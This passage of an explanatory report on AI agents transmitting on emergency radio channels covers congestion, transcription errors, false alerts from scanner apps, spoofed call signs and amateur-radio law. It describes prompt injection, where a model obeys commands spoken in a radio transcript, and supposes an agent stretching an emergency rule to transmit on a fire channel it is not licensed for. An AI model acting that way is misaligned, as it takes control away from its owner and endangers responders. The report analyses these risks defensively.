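Even a licensed station that sends accurate messages on the right channel can do harm by sending too many. Suppose ten shelters each have an agent that sends a 20-second status report every five minutes on the same channel. Together the agents use 200 of every 300 seconds, which leaves people only a third of the channel's time.

Delays grow much faster than traffic. If messages have the same length S, start at random times and wait in an orderly queue, a standard formula gives the average wait:

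W = ρS / (2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of time for which the channel is busy. With 20-second messages and a channel that is 67% busy, the average wait is 20 seconds. At 90% it is 90 seconds. Traffic has risen by about a third, and the wait has more than quadrupled. Real voice channels have no orderly queue, and people who have been waiting often start at the same instant, which wastes more time.

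Fire departments spread their radio traffic across channels to avoid congestion. TriData Corporation's *NIOSH Firefighter Radio Communications* (2003) describes departments that use several tactical channels to separate functions such as fire attack and search. Agents that send routine reports on one of those channels would undo much of the benefit. Trunked systems can also fill up because they have a limited number of frequencies.

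Many radios have an emergency button for people in danger. Firehouse's *NIOSH*, an article on the institute's findings, explains that the button alerts the dispatcher and everyone at the fire, and gives the caller priority on the radio system. That priority should help against an agent on the same system, but it can't stop a separate station from transmitting on the same frequency.

### Two stations that answer each other

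Automatic replies could fill a channel without carrying any useful traffic. RadioShaq's documented settings suggest how this could happen, but nobody appears to have tested this inference.

When automatic replies are on, the software answers any speech that contains one of its trigger phrases, by default "radioshaq" and "field station". Its acknowledgement repeats the caller's words, and in RadioShaq's example, these include "Field station". A second station with the same settings could mistake the acknowledgement for a new call.

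Two volunteer groups might run stations A and B on the same channel, each set to acknowledge any transmission containing the phrase "Field station, how copy?" If a caller whom only station A can hear says the phrase, station A repeats it in its reply. Station B hears that reply, detects the phrase and sends its own acknowledgement, which triggers station A again.

If each reply lasts 6 seconds and the next starts 2.5 seconds later, the stations would occupy the channel about 70% of the time, and the gaps would be too short for most calls for help. The 2.5 seconds include two delays from the RadioShaq settings file: the software waits for 0.8 seconds of silence before it treats speech as finished, then delays its reply by 0.5 seconds. The other 1.2 seconds allow for transcribing the speech and generating the answer.

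RadioShaq has a 5-second cooldown between a station's replies, but it would not break this loop because each station is already silent for 11 seconds between replies (two gaps of 2.5 seconds plus the other station's 6 seconds of speech).

The loop might get worse or die out. If each station repeats the whole previous message, the replies get longer because every round adds another "Acknowledged" and "Standing by". With 12 seconds of speech, the channel would be busy 83% of the time. But the printed example contains an ellipsis, which may mean the software cuts the repeated text to a fixed length. In that case, the extra words at the front would eventually push the trigger phrase past the cut, and the exchange would end. A speech recognition error could also end it.

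None of this can happen in the default listen-only mode. Requiring a person to approve each reply would also stop the loop, if that person noticed it. A similar option sends each reply automatically unless someone rejects it within 30 seconds. This would only slow the loop, which would still occupy roughly 16% of the channel's time.

Other settings could prevent the loop while keeping automatic replies:

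- The owner can require the trigger phrase at the start of a message. The acknowledgement starts with "Acknowledged", so it would not trigger the other station.
- Each group can choose a trigger phrase that no other station uses.
- Each station can respond only to messages that contain its own call sign. This filter is off by default. Setting it to a trusted caller's call sign would not help, because the acknowledgement repeats that too.
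- A cooldown of, say, 20 seconds should end this exchange if the software drops replies during the cooldown. If it merely postpones them, the loop would continue more slowly.

Two laptops joined by audio cables would be enough to test all this without putting anything on the air.

### Wireless devices that disturbed airport radar

The best real-world test of automatic listening involved machines simpler than AI agents. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz Unlicensed National* (Sanders, Drocella and colleagues, 2019), a US government case study, describes how wireless internet equipment came to share frequencies with radar. Some of those radars warn airports of microbursts, sudden downdraughts that can bring down an aircraft. One contributed to a crash at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1985 that killed 137 people.

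The rules required the equipment to listen to a channel for at least 60 seconds and find no radar before transmitting, then keep checking between its own data packets. If it detected a radar, the whole network had to leave the channel within 10 seconds, transmit for no more than about a quarter of a second in total during that time, and stay away for 30 minutes. Government and industry spent about ten years developing the scheme, and US regulators tested each model before it went on sale.

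It still failed in places. The devices were on the market by July 2006, and in early 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration reported interference to its airport radars, with San Juan and New York among the worst areas. According to *Weather Radar Interference Enforcement*, a page from the US communications regulator, the FCC, much of the interference came from devices operating outdoors in the same band as the radars. Radars that track rockets at launch sites experienced similar interference.

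The interference had several causes. Some installers set the country to Brazil or another place without the listening rule, which removed the one-minute wait and every later interruption. Others fitted stronger antennas than the law allowed. Some devices passed the laboratory tests but missed real radars, partly because the test signals did not match real radar signals closely enough. Manufacturers also released software updates that accidentally disabled radar detection, and the regulator did not normally retest devices after an update.

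An AI agent could fail in each of these ways. RadioShaq's region setting serves much the same purpose as the country menu. A new version of the software or the language model could change how an agent behaves after somebody has approved it. The agent's own users may also have a reason to turn off a safeguard, as the installers did.

Voice channels are harder to protect than radar because their listeners may be away from the transmitter, whereas a radar transmits and receives at the same place. Sanders and colleagues explain that engineers set the detection threshold by assuming that a signal weakens equally in both directions. If a device receives the radar only faintly, the radar should receive the device only faintly too. In the hidden-transmitter example, the firefighter transmits from one place and the commander listens in another, so an agent that cannot hear the firefighter still does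 not know how its own transmissions would affect the commander.

Even the radar scheme has a gap of this kind, because only the central station of each wireless network listens for radars, on behalf of all the others. A remote unit on a hilltop could have a clear path to a radar that the central station can't detect. Sanders and colleagues know of no case of this happening, but they consider it possible. They also note that a few milliwatts can cause harmful interference to a radar tens of kilometres away.

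Stopping the interference took years. The FCC suspended approval of new devices for nearly three years, had manufacturers lock the country setting, and took 53 enforcement actions between 2007 and September 2019. Some operators broke the rules again after the FCC fined them.

Enforcement against radio interference can take years. TV Technology's *FCC Cites Skybeam for FAA 5 GHz Radar Interference* reports that in September 2011, FCC staff traced interference with the radar for Denver's airport to a tower in Parker, Colorado. They confirmed the source the next day by testing with the transmitter off and then on. Skybeam's $12,000 fine followed in February 2014. An incident commander who loses a channel may have only minutes to find the transmitter responsible.

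## What happens when an agent misreads or is deceived by what it hears?

An agent can do harm even when it transmits on the right channel at the right moment, because its message depends on a transcript that may be wrong. A person who mishears a radio call often notices that it makes no sense and asks again. Speech recognition software tends to produce a fluent sentence even when the transcription is wrong, and a language model that works from the transcript has no access to the audio.

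### Why radio speech is hard to recognise

An analogue voice channel carries roughly 300 to 3,000 hertz, which cuts off much of the hiss that distinguishes an "s" from an "f". Digital radios compress speech heavily and lose other detail. Wind, sirens and breathing masks add noise. A speaker who starts talking before the radio is ready loses the first word, which is often a call sign. When a stronger FM signal captures the receiver halfway through a message, software may join the beginning of one person's sentence to the end of another's.

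The messages are also short and full of codes. For *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) collected about 62,000 Chicago police transmissions, averaging less than three seconds each. In these transmissions, "fourteen twelve" means the unit that patrols beat 1412, but a speech recogniser has little information to distinguish it from a time or a house number.

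People also find this audio hard to transcribe. When two of the project's transcribers worked on the same recording, their versions typically differed in 26% to 29% of the words, although some differences were only in spelling. About 13% of the transmissions contained something that a transcriber marked as unintelligible, which software rarely does.

### One wrong word or ten

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

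WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the software inserts enough words.

Word error rate counts every word equally. For example, a crew might radio this 20-word message: "Uh, Command, this is, um, Ladder Two, we have two people at fifteen Mill Street, they are on the roof." A transcript that changes only "fifteen" to "fifty" has an error rate of 5%, but it sends the rescuers to the wrong house. If the transcript instead reads "Command Ladder Two two people fifteen Mill Street on roof", it has lost ten words, an error rate of 50%, and the rescuers would still go to the right place.

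Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, developed a score that reflects this difference. They used 1,000 real messages between pilots and ground controllers at Singapore's Changi Airport. Five tower controllers from Beijing rated how much it would matter to lose each kind of detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, a call sign scored 1.00, a runway 0.95, a radio frequency 0.30 and a greeting 0.05.

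A message's score is the total weight of the important details the system got right, divided by the total weight of all of them. An instruction to contact another controller has three important details: the call sign (weight 1.00), the frequency (0.30) and the controller's name (0.25). The call sign has the most weight because an error there may lead the wrong aircraft to act on the instruction. A system that gets only the frequency wrong scores 1.25/1.55, or 0.81, while one that gets only the call sign wrong scores 0.55/1.55, or 0.35. Mistaking the type of instruction lowers the score further, and for a high-risk type, such as an order to hold position, the score drops to zero.

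The best of 11 language models averaged 0.69 when given accurate written transcripts. Newer models may well do better, but speech recognition caused a much larger loss. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 0.45 on the accurate transcripts and 0.07 on transcripts from Whisper-large, a version of OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser that had not been trained on air traffic control speech.

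### Error rates on radio traffic

The newest tests on police radio come from Johns Hopkins University and Providence College. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard speech recognisers on Baltimore police recordings. *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (Chaparala, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the three on audio from Baltimore and Chicago. Its error rates were lower, partly because it counted "ten four", "10-4" and "104" as the same answer.

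Two other projects cover aircraft and ships. *ATCCaps* (2026) introduces a collection of air traffic recordings and tests a recogniser already trained on such speech. *SeaAlert* (Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) creates synthetic distress calls from ships and adds marine VHF radio noise.

| Study | Audio | Recogniser | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Chicago police | Standard | 48–51% |
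| Srivastava and colleagues | Chicago police | Trained on Chicago police radio | 27% |
| Molloy and colleagues | Baltimore police | Standard | 48–68% |
| Chaparala and colleagues | Baltimore and Chicago police | Standard | 34–44% |
| *ATCCaps* | Air traffic control | Trained on air traffic speech | 15–20% |
| Atia and colleagues | Synthetic maritime distress calls with noise | Standard | 30–36% |

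Transcription errors often fall on the words that matter most. In Baltimore, Whisper was especially likely to miss "10", "4" and "9", which are parts of common police codes, and "Adam", the police word for the letter A. A wrong number can change a code's meaning, since "10-23" means that an officer has arrived at the scene and "10-31" means a crime in progress. Even after Molloy and colleagues trained Whisper on Baltimore recordings, the three numbers were still among the 20 words it missed most often. In the air traffic tests, many of the remaining errors were in long call signs and place names. The transcript of one simulated ship's message gave its call sign, ABC1234, as "ABC-34", but gave its position correctly.

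Training on local recordings clearly helps, but the gains may not carry over to other places. In preliminary experiments by Chaparala and colleagues, training on one city's police radio sometimes made a recogniser worse on another's. A volunteer who trains an agent on recordings of their home fire department could therefore find it less accurate at a disaster two states away.

Nobody has established how low the error rate must be. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a test system for aviation, notes that the effect of recent accuracy gains on flight safety is still uncertain, because word error rate doesn't measure what pilots and controllers do with a mistaken transcript.

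### SIREN's results and its rule about tone

SIREN, the system that extracts information from emergency voice traffic, had a much higher error rate in one case than its overall rates suggest. In the second of the five scenarios, an 88-second exchange among four speakers, noise raised the laptop recogniser's error rate from 15.3% to 39.8%. The online service's error rate rose from 12.8% to 17.9% on the same audio.

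Saavedra and colleagues then ran each scenario five times with clean audio and five times with noisy audio, and checked four kinds of output by hand. They used only the online service for this, so the results don't show how SIREN would perform without the internet.

| Output | Success with clean audio | Main change with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 100% in four scenarios, 0% in the hardest | One scenario fell to 80% |
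| Responding units | 100% in four scenarios, 60% in the hardest | One scenario fell to 80% |
| Number of speakers | 100% in two scenarios, 0% in three | None |
| Communication needs, such as a video link | 100% in four scenarios, 40% in the simplest | None |

No run identified all the locations in the hardest scenario, which had six speakers and more place names than the others. A separate mapping service could also put a correctly extracted street name in the wrong place, because it had to choose among places with the same name. Processing averaged 46 seconds per scenario, a long time for a caller to wait for a reply.

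The four outputs do not include severity, so there is no evidence that SIREN's severity ratings become more accurate when it raises them for a distressed tone or lowers them for a neutral one. To apply this rule, SIREN averages the sentiment ratings that the online service gives to each segment of the transcript.

Averaging makes the problem of the calm responder worse. On a scale from -1 to +1, nine neutral segments and one panicked segment at -0.9 average -0.09, which is close to neutral. A single cry for help in a long, disciplined exchange could therefore leave the rating unchanged or lower it. The rule also depends on the online service, so the same call might get a different rating if the internet connection fails.

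*TRIDENT* (2025), a design for sorting emergency calls in Caribbean-accented English, lets distress in a caller's voice raise the call's priority but not override what the caller says. If the software can't make out the words and the caller sounds distressed, the call goes to a dispatcher immediately.

This design relies on the recogniser's confidence to decide whether a transcript is good enough, which may not work on two-way radio. When Chaparala and colleagues used confidence scores to discard bad transcripts of police radio, the filter removed less than two of about 24 hours of audio. In three of four tests, the error rate of the remaining transcripts barely changed. TRIDENT's rule that tone can only raise a priority is the safer part of its approach, and SIREN could adopt it by dropping the downward adjustment.

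### Words that nobody said

Speech recognisers sometimes produce text that has no basis in the recording. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Koenecke and colleagues found invented content in about 1% of Whisper transcripts, and that roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. It also cites Barański and colleagues, who gave one version of Whisper clips without speech and found that it produced text for 40.3% of them. Cowboy State Daily's *AI Dispatch App Reports Man Killed At Gillette Apartments* (2026) mentions an example from Koenecke's study in which the transcript included terror, a knife and a killing that were not in the recording.

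Other recognisers have the same weakness. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, four of them wrote text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise, while the study's own system did so for 4.5%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted the internal signals of the same version of Whisper that Barański and colleagues had tested. This reduced the rate from 87% to 27% on their own collection of non-speech sounds. The rates vary too much between test collections to predict how often a recogniser would make this error on a given radio channel.

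Emergency channels carry a lot of sound that isn't speech, such as static or wind blowing into an open microphone. If a receiver picked up 200 such bursts in a day and the transcription software produced text for 27% of them, the agent would receive 54 messages that nobody sent. Requiring a trigger phrase would remove nearly all of these, but an agent that listens for distress calls can't require one because a trapped person won't know it.

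### Apps that turned radio traffic into false alerts

There are already cases of misread emergency traffic. CrimeRadar, a phone app, uses speech recognition and generative AI to summarise public-safety radio traffic across the United States and sends alerts to its users. Citizen, a rival app, also uses AI to write alerts.

Many of the errors started with words that sound alike. A police officer in Bend, Oregon, was at "Shop with a Cop", an event where officers take children shopping for toys. The CrimeRadar app turned this into "shot with a cop" and suggested that somebody had shot an officer, Tangermann reports in *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation*. An Athol Daily News reporter found the recording murky but could make out the real words. The newspaper also cites a December 2025 BBC report that the app had sent several false or inaccurate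 alerts since October.

In April 2026, CrimeRadar falsely reported a shooting at an elementary school in Mount Vernon, Missouri, and school officials activated their emergency plan. The company said its system had transcribed "show me out at" as "shooting at", according to Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids*. Later that month, in Orange, Massachusetts, an AI scanner app changed a person's name to "shooter at Town Hall". 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* describes how a "motor vehicle accident" became a "murder vehicle accident". Citizen published such alerts before any employee had checked them, three sources told the outlet.

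In other cases, software mistook exercises for real emergencies. In January 2026, residents of Frederick, Colorado, received an alert about a commercial fire downtown after an app misread a firefighters' training exercise, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026). In Waco, Texas, an app merged traffic from two police channels and turned an exercise into a report of a wounded officer, according to KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*. In laboratory tests by Atia and colleagues, both classifiers misjudged all three of the drill messages they tried.

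A location error can place an incident in the wrong town. According to Moyer's *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report*, CrimeRadar told its users that a 17-year-old had been shot in downtown Columbia, Missouri, at 7:13 one morning. No such shooting had taken place. The police chief said the app had drawn on dispatches from three other counties, according to KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting*. The app also cited a "Genevieve County", which does not exist, although Missouri has a Ste. Genevieve County.

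In the newest case, from November 2026, CrimeRadar reported a possible homicide behind an apartment complex in Gillette, Wyoming. Deputies had in fact stopped a woman there and arrested her on a warrant. A sheriff's lieutenant told Cowboy State Daily that he could find nothing in the incident that might have sounded like a homicide. A user had edited the entry, so the software may not be responsible for everything in it.

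CrimeRadar apologised for the Mount Vernon alert and said it had strengthened its checks on incidents involving schools and firearms. It also says a person reviews incidents involving children, and it tells users in a disclaimer to verify its summaries with official sources. Even so, a Virginia school district said in late October that the app had falsely reported an 11-year-old had overdosed at school and stopped breathing.

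We can't tell from these cases how often the apps are wrong, because journalists rarely write about accurate alerts. The police chief in Greenfield, Massachusetts, confirmed the details of a CrimeRadar summary about a man with a knife in a shop, but the app had the time wrong by three hours.

### What a transmitter would add

Errors by CrimeRadar and Citizen frightened residents and led some to call dispatchers, but the apps can only listen and publish, so they could not transmit on the channels responders were using.

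A transmitting agent could broadcast a false report of a "shooter at Town Hall" directly on a police channel. In Orange, the neighbouring town's police chief telephoned his colleague to check the report, but officers who hear one over the air may turn around within seconds and leave a real incident. People act quickly on false warnings, as they did after the mistaken missile alert in Hawaii in 2018.

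An agent's error could also seem to be confirmed when others repeat it. A scanner app might transcribe and publish the agent's transmission, or a second agent might relay it on another band. A dispatcher who then saw the same report from two places could reasonably assume that two witnesses had made it independently.

### Why most distress alerts could be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when real emergencies are rare. For example, an agent might monitor 20,000 messages, of which 10 are real distress calls. If it detects 95% of the real calls and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the other messages, it will produce about 100 false alerts and 9 or 10 correct ones.

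On average, the agent detects 9.5 of the 10 distress calls. The other 19,990 messages produce about 100 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real, called the precision, is

P = 9.5 / (9.5 + 100) ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. If the agent relayed every alert in a 20-second transmission, the false ones would take up 33 minutes of airtime. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one message in 2,000.

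The agent can also miss calls. If its misses are independent, there is a 40% chance that it will miss at least one of the ten. Making it more sensitive would reduce that risk but would usually produce more false alarms.

The assumed figures may be optimistic. Of Atia and colleagues' two classifiers, the one that performed better under noise recognised only 80% of distress messages even in clean written text. Their test also used equal numbers of distress, urgent, safety and routine messages, which is suitable for comparing classifiers but not for estimating how many false alarms the system would raise on a channel where almost all messages are routine.

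Alerts with a precision of 9% can still be useful if they go to a person. Playing back 110 ten-second recordings takes about 18 minutes, spread over the whole operation, and uses no airtime. The same precision would be unacceptable for an agent that transmits each alert without human review.

### Do the usual remedies work?

An agent could check each alert before relaying it. The table shows how two such checks would perform on the same 20,000 messages. The assumptions are illustrative because no study has measured these checks on a working radio channel.

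| Check before relaying | Assumption | Real calls relayed | False alarms relayed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Second recogniser must agree | Its errors are independent of the first one's | 9.0 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Second recogniser must agree | It repeats half of the false alarms | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |
| Read-back to the speaker | Speakers correct 90% of false alarms, and every real caller confirms | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
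| Read-back to the speaker | As above, but a third of real callers can't answer | 6.3 | 10 | 39% |

A second recogniser probably helps less than it would if its errors were independent of the first's, because both programs receive the same clipped and noisy audio and both have learned from speech in which "shooting at" is far more common than "show me out at". Disagreement between them is a good reason to involve a person, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the transcript is right.

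Asking a language model whether a transcript is plausible has a similar weakness. Chaparala and colleagues tried this on Baltimore police radio. The model rejected about a third of the audio, and the word error rate of the remaining transcripts fell from 39% to 33%, a better result than confidence scores gave. The check might still miss some of the most dangerous errors, because a mistaken transcript such as "Shots fired at the school" is a plausible police message.

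Read-back lets the speaker, who knows what was meant, check what the agent heard. It works best when the agent repeats only the details that matter and waits for an answer. Saying "Confirm one five Mill Street" takes about two seconds. RadioShaq's fixed acknowledgement does not ask for an answer. The speaker also has to be listening, and a tired speaker may agree to a wrong address.

If nobody answers when the agent reads a message back, the software may have invented the message, or the caller may be running out of air and unable to reply. In either case, the agent should pass the recording to a person rather than drop the call or relay the message as fact.

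Asking a speaker to repeat a message helps when the cause of the error was temporary, such as a passing siren. If random noise makes a recogniser get an address wrong 30% of the time, two attempts would both fail only 9% of the time. If the recogniser isn't equipped to recognise the street name, the second attempt will probably fail too. Asking the speaker to spell the name or give the number one digit at a time is more useful than "say again", though the Baltimore results suggest that recognisers also perform poorly when police spell words out. Each repeat takes airtime and effort from someone who may have little to spare, so one repeat is a sensible limit before the agent calls in a person.

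### When the speaker isn't who they claim to be

Most analogue voice radio gives listeners no proof of who is talking. Anyone within range who has a compatible radio can speak on the channel and claim any call sign, because call signs are simply spoken aloud. Experienced dispatchers partly make up for this by recognising their colleagues' voices and noticing when a message doesn't fit what they know about the incident.

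An agent that works from a transcript can't hear the speaker's voice. Software that tells speakers apart offers little help, as SIREN miscounted them in three of its five scenarios. Similar-sounding synthetic voices partly caused the errors, but Saavedra and colleagues expect compression on real radio channels to weaken the differences between speakers too. Even a familiar voice is weaker evidence of who is speaking now that scammers use AI to clone voices.

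RadioShaq's documentation includes a sample exchange in which a user gives the call sign K5ABC and asks for access to the relay between bands. The station replies that the user is approved and registered under that call sign. The example shows no proof of identity other than the user's claim. If a station worked this way, a stranger could have it relay a false message in its own voice, and listeners might believe the message because they trust the station.

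### When received words act as commands

Unlike older radio equipment, a language model may follow a command in the transcript of a radio call as though it had come from the model's owner. This can happen because the model receives both the transcript and its owner's instructions as text, and it can't always tell them apart. Security researchers call this weakness prompt injection.

Filtering out commands would not work on a radio channel because much of the genuine traffic is commands. "All units, move to channel 6" is a normal order from the communications unit leader, but the same words from someone else could be sabotage. A speech recognition error could also turn a harmless remark into an order.

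The possible damage depends on what the model can do after reading the transcript. RadioShaq's optional background process passes received speech to a planning loop that can use the transmitter. A safer design would give radio transcripts to a model that has no tools and can only fill in a form with the place, the need and the claimed call sign. Fixed rules or a person would then decide what to do next. This stops a caller from taking control of the agent, but the form may still contain false information.

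### The Dallas sirens

Machines that act on unauthenticated radio signals have caused trouble before. Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, all 156 outdoor warning sirens in Dallas, Texas, sounded although there was no storm. They continued on and off for about an hour and a half, until officials shut the system down. Residents made more than 4,000 calls to 911. City officials said somebody had triggered the sirens by radio, without breaking into a computer network. The city then added encryption.

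The sirens worked as designed, and no AI was involved. They responded to a valid signal but could not check who had sent it. An AI agent could be easier to deceive because it accepts ordinary sentences rather than requiring a particular signal. It could also be harder to deceive if it checked the request against other information, such as the calm weather. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger for agents on the radio.

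### What authentication can and cannot do

Authentication gives a receiver evidence of who sent a message. A digital radio or data link can attach a short code, calculated from the message and a secret key, which a receiver with the right key can verify. The calculation must also include the time or a running number, or a recording of an old message would pass the check. A spoken password is much weaker on an open channel because everyone listening knows it after its first use.

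Encryption alone does not prove that a speaker is who they claim to be. All the radios in a group often share one key, so a message that decrypts properly could have come from any of them. A lost or stolen radio may keep working until an administrator disables it.

A genuine sender can also be wrong. After a false alert in Boulder, a fire department spokesperson warned that dispatch traffic can be incomplete and unverified before crews reach the scene, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas. Authentication would confirm that a dispatcher had reported an apartment fire, but it could not confirm the fire or correct errors in the transcript.

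The most serious limit of authentication in a disaster is that many people who need help have no key. Crews arrive from other states with different equipment, and survivors may call for help on borrowed radios. An agent that ignored unauthenticated callers would be hard to fool, but it would leave these people unheard. It makes more sense to require authentication for commands, such as changing a channel or accessing a relay, and to let anyone report an emergency. The agent can immediately pass an unverified call to a dispatcher, labelled as unverified and with the recording attached.

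## When may a machine lawfully transmit in a disaster?

In the United States, a licensed person must be responsible for everything an AI agent sends through an amateur transmitter. Part 97, the federal rules for amateur radio, regulates stations and the people who control them, and does not mention artificial intelligence. Whether an agent may transmit therefore depends mainly on where its operator is, what kind of signal it sends and whose message it carries.

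### The operator and the control point

Part 97 (eCFR, June 2026) requires every amateur station to have a control operator while it transmits. The operator must be a person with a US amateur licence or an accepted foreign one, so an agent can't fill the role, even if it could pass the licence exam.

The operator works at a control point, which need not be next to the transmitter. Under local control, the operator adjusts the station directly. Under remote control, the operator works through a link, such as an internet connection to a transmitter on a hill. Any amateur station may use local or remote control. Under automatic control, devices and procedures keep the station within the rules, and the operator need not be at the control point.

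An unattended station qualifies as automatically controlled only if its devices and procedures achieve compliance. An agent that sometimes transmits at 80 times the requested power would have trouble meeting that requirement. The absent operator also remains responsible for the station's immediate proper operation.

An agent with an operator sitting beside it fits these definitions awkwardly. If the agent chooses the frequency and keys the transmitter, the operator isn't adjusting the station directly, as local control requires. But automatic control describes a station that complies with the rules without an operator present, and here the operator is present. Part 97 doesn't settle which definition applies, though a sensible reading is that the operator has local control as long as they can see each setting and stop each transmission.

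### Which stations may run unattended

Apart from satellites, four kinds of amateur station may run under automatic control.

| Station | What it transmits | Main limits under automatic control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeater | Another amateur's signal, at the same moment on a different channel | Most amateur frequencies above 29.5 MHz |
| Auxiliary station | Point-to-point traffic within a group of cooperating stations | Most amateur frequencies above 144.5 MHz |
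| Beacon | One-way signals, mainly for studying how radio waves travel | 100 watts, on five narrow segments or above 902 MHz |
| Digital station | Data or radioteletype, an older form of text transmission | Any amateur band from 50 MHz up, with tight restrictions below that |

If an FCC regional director notifies the station that it is transmitting improperly or causing harmful interference, automatic control must stop. It may not resume without the director's approval.

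Unattended stations are also restricted in how they pass messages for other people. If a shelter manager without a licence asks a volunteer to radio for insulin, the request is a third-party message under Part 97. A station under automatic control may send such messages as data or radioteletype but not by voice. The shelter manager may speak into the microphone if an operator is at the control point and continuously monitors and supervises.

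Control operators must give priority to stations providing emergency communications "at all times and on all frequencies", but not to drills in the amateur civil defence service. An agent that applied this rule exactly would have to tell a drill from a real emergency, which both of Atia and colleagues' classifiers failed to do. It would be safer for the agent to give way to drills as well.

### Three agents under the amateur rules

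An agent that drafts messages for a licensed operator at the radio raises the fewest legal problems. The operator reads the draft, corrects it and transmits it under local control. The operator must also ensure that the station sends its call sign at least every ten minutes during each exchange and again at the end. Having software key the transmitter after the operator approves each message probably makes no legal difference. But a company could not sell this as a relay service on amateur frequencies, because Part 97 generally bars paid messages and messages in which the operator has a financial interest.

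An agent that answers by voice while nobody is at the control point is much harder to justify. RadioShaq would be such an agent if its owner turned on automatic replies and went home. The station isn't a repeater, because it composes a reply instead of retransmitting a signal, and the rule for digital stations doesn't cover speech. It probably isn't an auxiliary station either, because it answers anyone who says the trigger phrase instead of exchanging point-to-point traffic within a group. Even if it were one, the agent could not pass on the shelter manager's request by voice.

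The owner could probably solve this by controlling the station remotely, listening over the internet and able to stop each reply. For remote control, Part 97 requires a working link, protection against unauthorised transmissions and a three-minute limit on transmitting if the link malfunctions. An owner who wants certainty before a disaster can ask the FCC for a declaratory ruling, a formal answer on how its rules apply.

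Relaying someone else's audio can break other rules. Ordinary amateur stations may not automatically retransmit the signals of other amateur stations. No amateur station may retransmit signals from other radio services, with narrow exceptions such as government weather forecasts. An agent that recorded a fire dispatcher and replayed the audio on an amateur band would break the second rule even with an operator present. It is less clear whether a synthetic voice reading a summary of the dispatcher's words counts as retransmission.

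Agents that relay data have the most freedom to operate unattended. In the amateur bands from 50 MHz up, they may generally send data under automatic control, including messages for other people. Below 30 MHz, where signals can cross a continent, they may do so freely only in nine segments totalling 135 kHz. In the 40-metre band, which is 300 kHz wide in the Americas, the segment is 5 kHz wide. Elsewhere below 30 MHz, an unattended station may only answer a station under local or remote control, using no more than 500 Hz of bandwidth, so two unattended agents could not lawfully communicate with each other there.

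Part 97 also divides responsibility when amateur stations forward messages in a chain. The operator who originates a message is primarily accountable for any violation in it. Operators who inadvertently forward a violation are not accountable, but they must stop once they know about it. The first station to forward the message must either authenticate the sending station or accept accountability for any violation in the messages it forwards. If an agent running that first station accepts a spoken call sign as proof of identity, its owner has probably accepted that accountability without realising it.

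This protection suits software that forwards messages unchanged. If an agent's language model shortens "two people need insulin by six" to "two people need insulin", the agent has written a new message, and its owner may no longer be able to claim that the station only forwarded it.

Part 97 generally rules out encryption on amateur frequencies because it bars messages "encoded for the purpose of obscuring their meaning". An authentication code should be acceptable because it leaves the message readable. It would also help the first forwarding station meet its duty to authenticate.

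### What the emergency provisions permit

Two sections of Part 97 relax these rules in emergencies. Section 97.403 lets an amateur station use "any means of radiocommunication at its disposal" to meet essential communication needs when three conditions apply:

- The need concerns the immediate safety of human life and immediate protection of property.
- The communication is essential to that need.
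- Normal communication systems are not available.

Section 97.405 allows a station in distress to use any means to attract attention, report its condition and location, and obtain help. It also allows another station to use any means of radiocommunication to assist. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) Radio Regulations, the treaty that coordinates radio use among countries, contain a similar exception in provision 4.9 for stations in distress and those helping them. This exception is closer to section 97.405 than to section 97.403, which has wider wording.

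A language model could easily give too much weight to the words "any means" in section 97.403 and too little to the conditions. Suppose a shelter loses its internet connection during a flood, and its agent, which has a radio that can reach the county fire channel, hears that an elderly man needs oxygen. Because life is at risk and its own link has failed, the agent might conclude that the section allows it to transmit on that channel. But normal communications may still be available, since someone at the shelter may have a working mobile phone or a deputy with a police radio may be at the door.

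An apparent emergency may also be a transcription error. If an agent left its authorised frequencies every time the distress detector described earlier raised an alert, there would usually be no emergency.

Both sections say only that "no provision of these rules" prevents such use. Read literally, this sets aside the FCC's rules but not the Communications Act, the federal statute that requires a licence to transmit and prohibits wilful interference. The FCC probably would not punish a trapped person for calling on the only radio within reach, but someone who was merely trying to be useful has less reason to expect leniency.

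A designer can keep the exception available but have a person, rather than the model, decide whether it applies and whether to use another service's frequency. The agent can give that person the facts. If nobody is there to decide, the agent can keep calling on the frequencies it is allowed to use.

### The amateur who said he was helping

On 17 and 18 July 2021, the US Forest Service and the Idaho Department of Lands were using 151.145 MHz to direct aircraft fighting a 1,000-acre wildfire near Elk River, Idaho. The FCC found that Jason Frawley, who owned a communications company, transmitted on that frequency eight times. He held an Amateur Extra licence, the highest class of amateur licence in the United States, but had no licence to transmit on 151.145 MHz.

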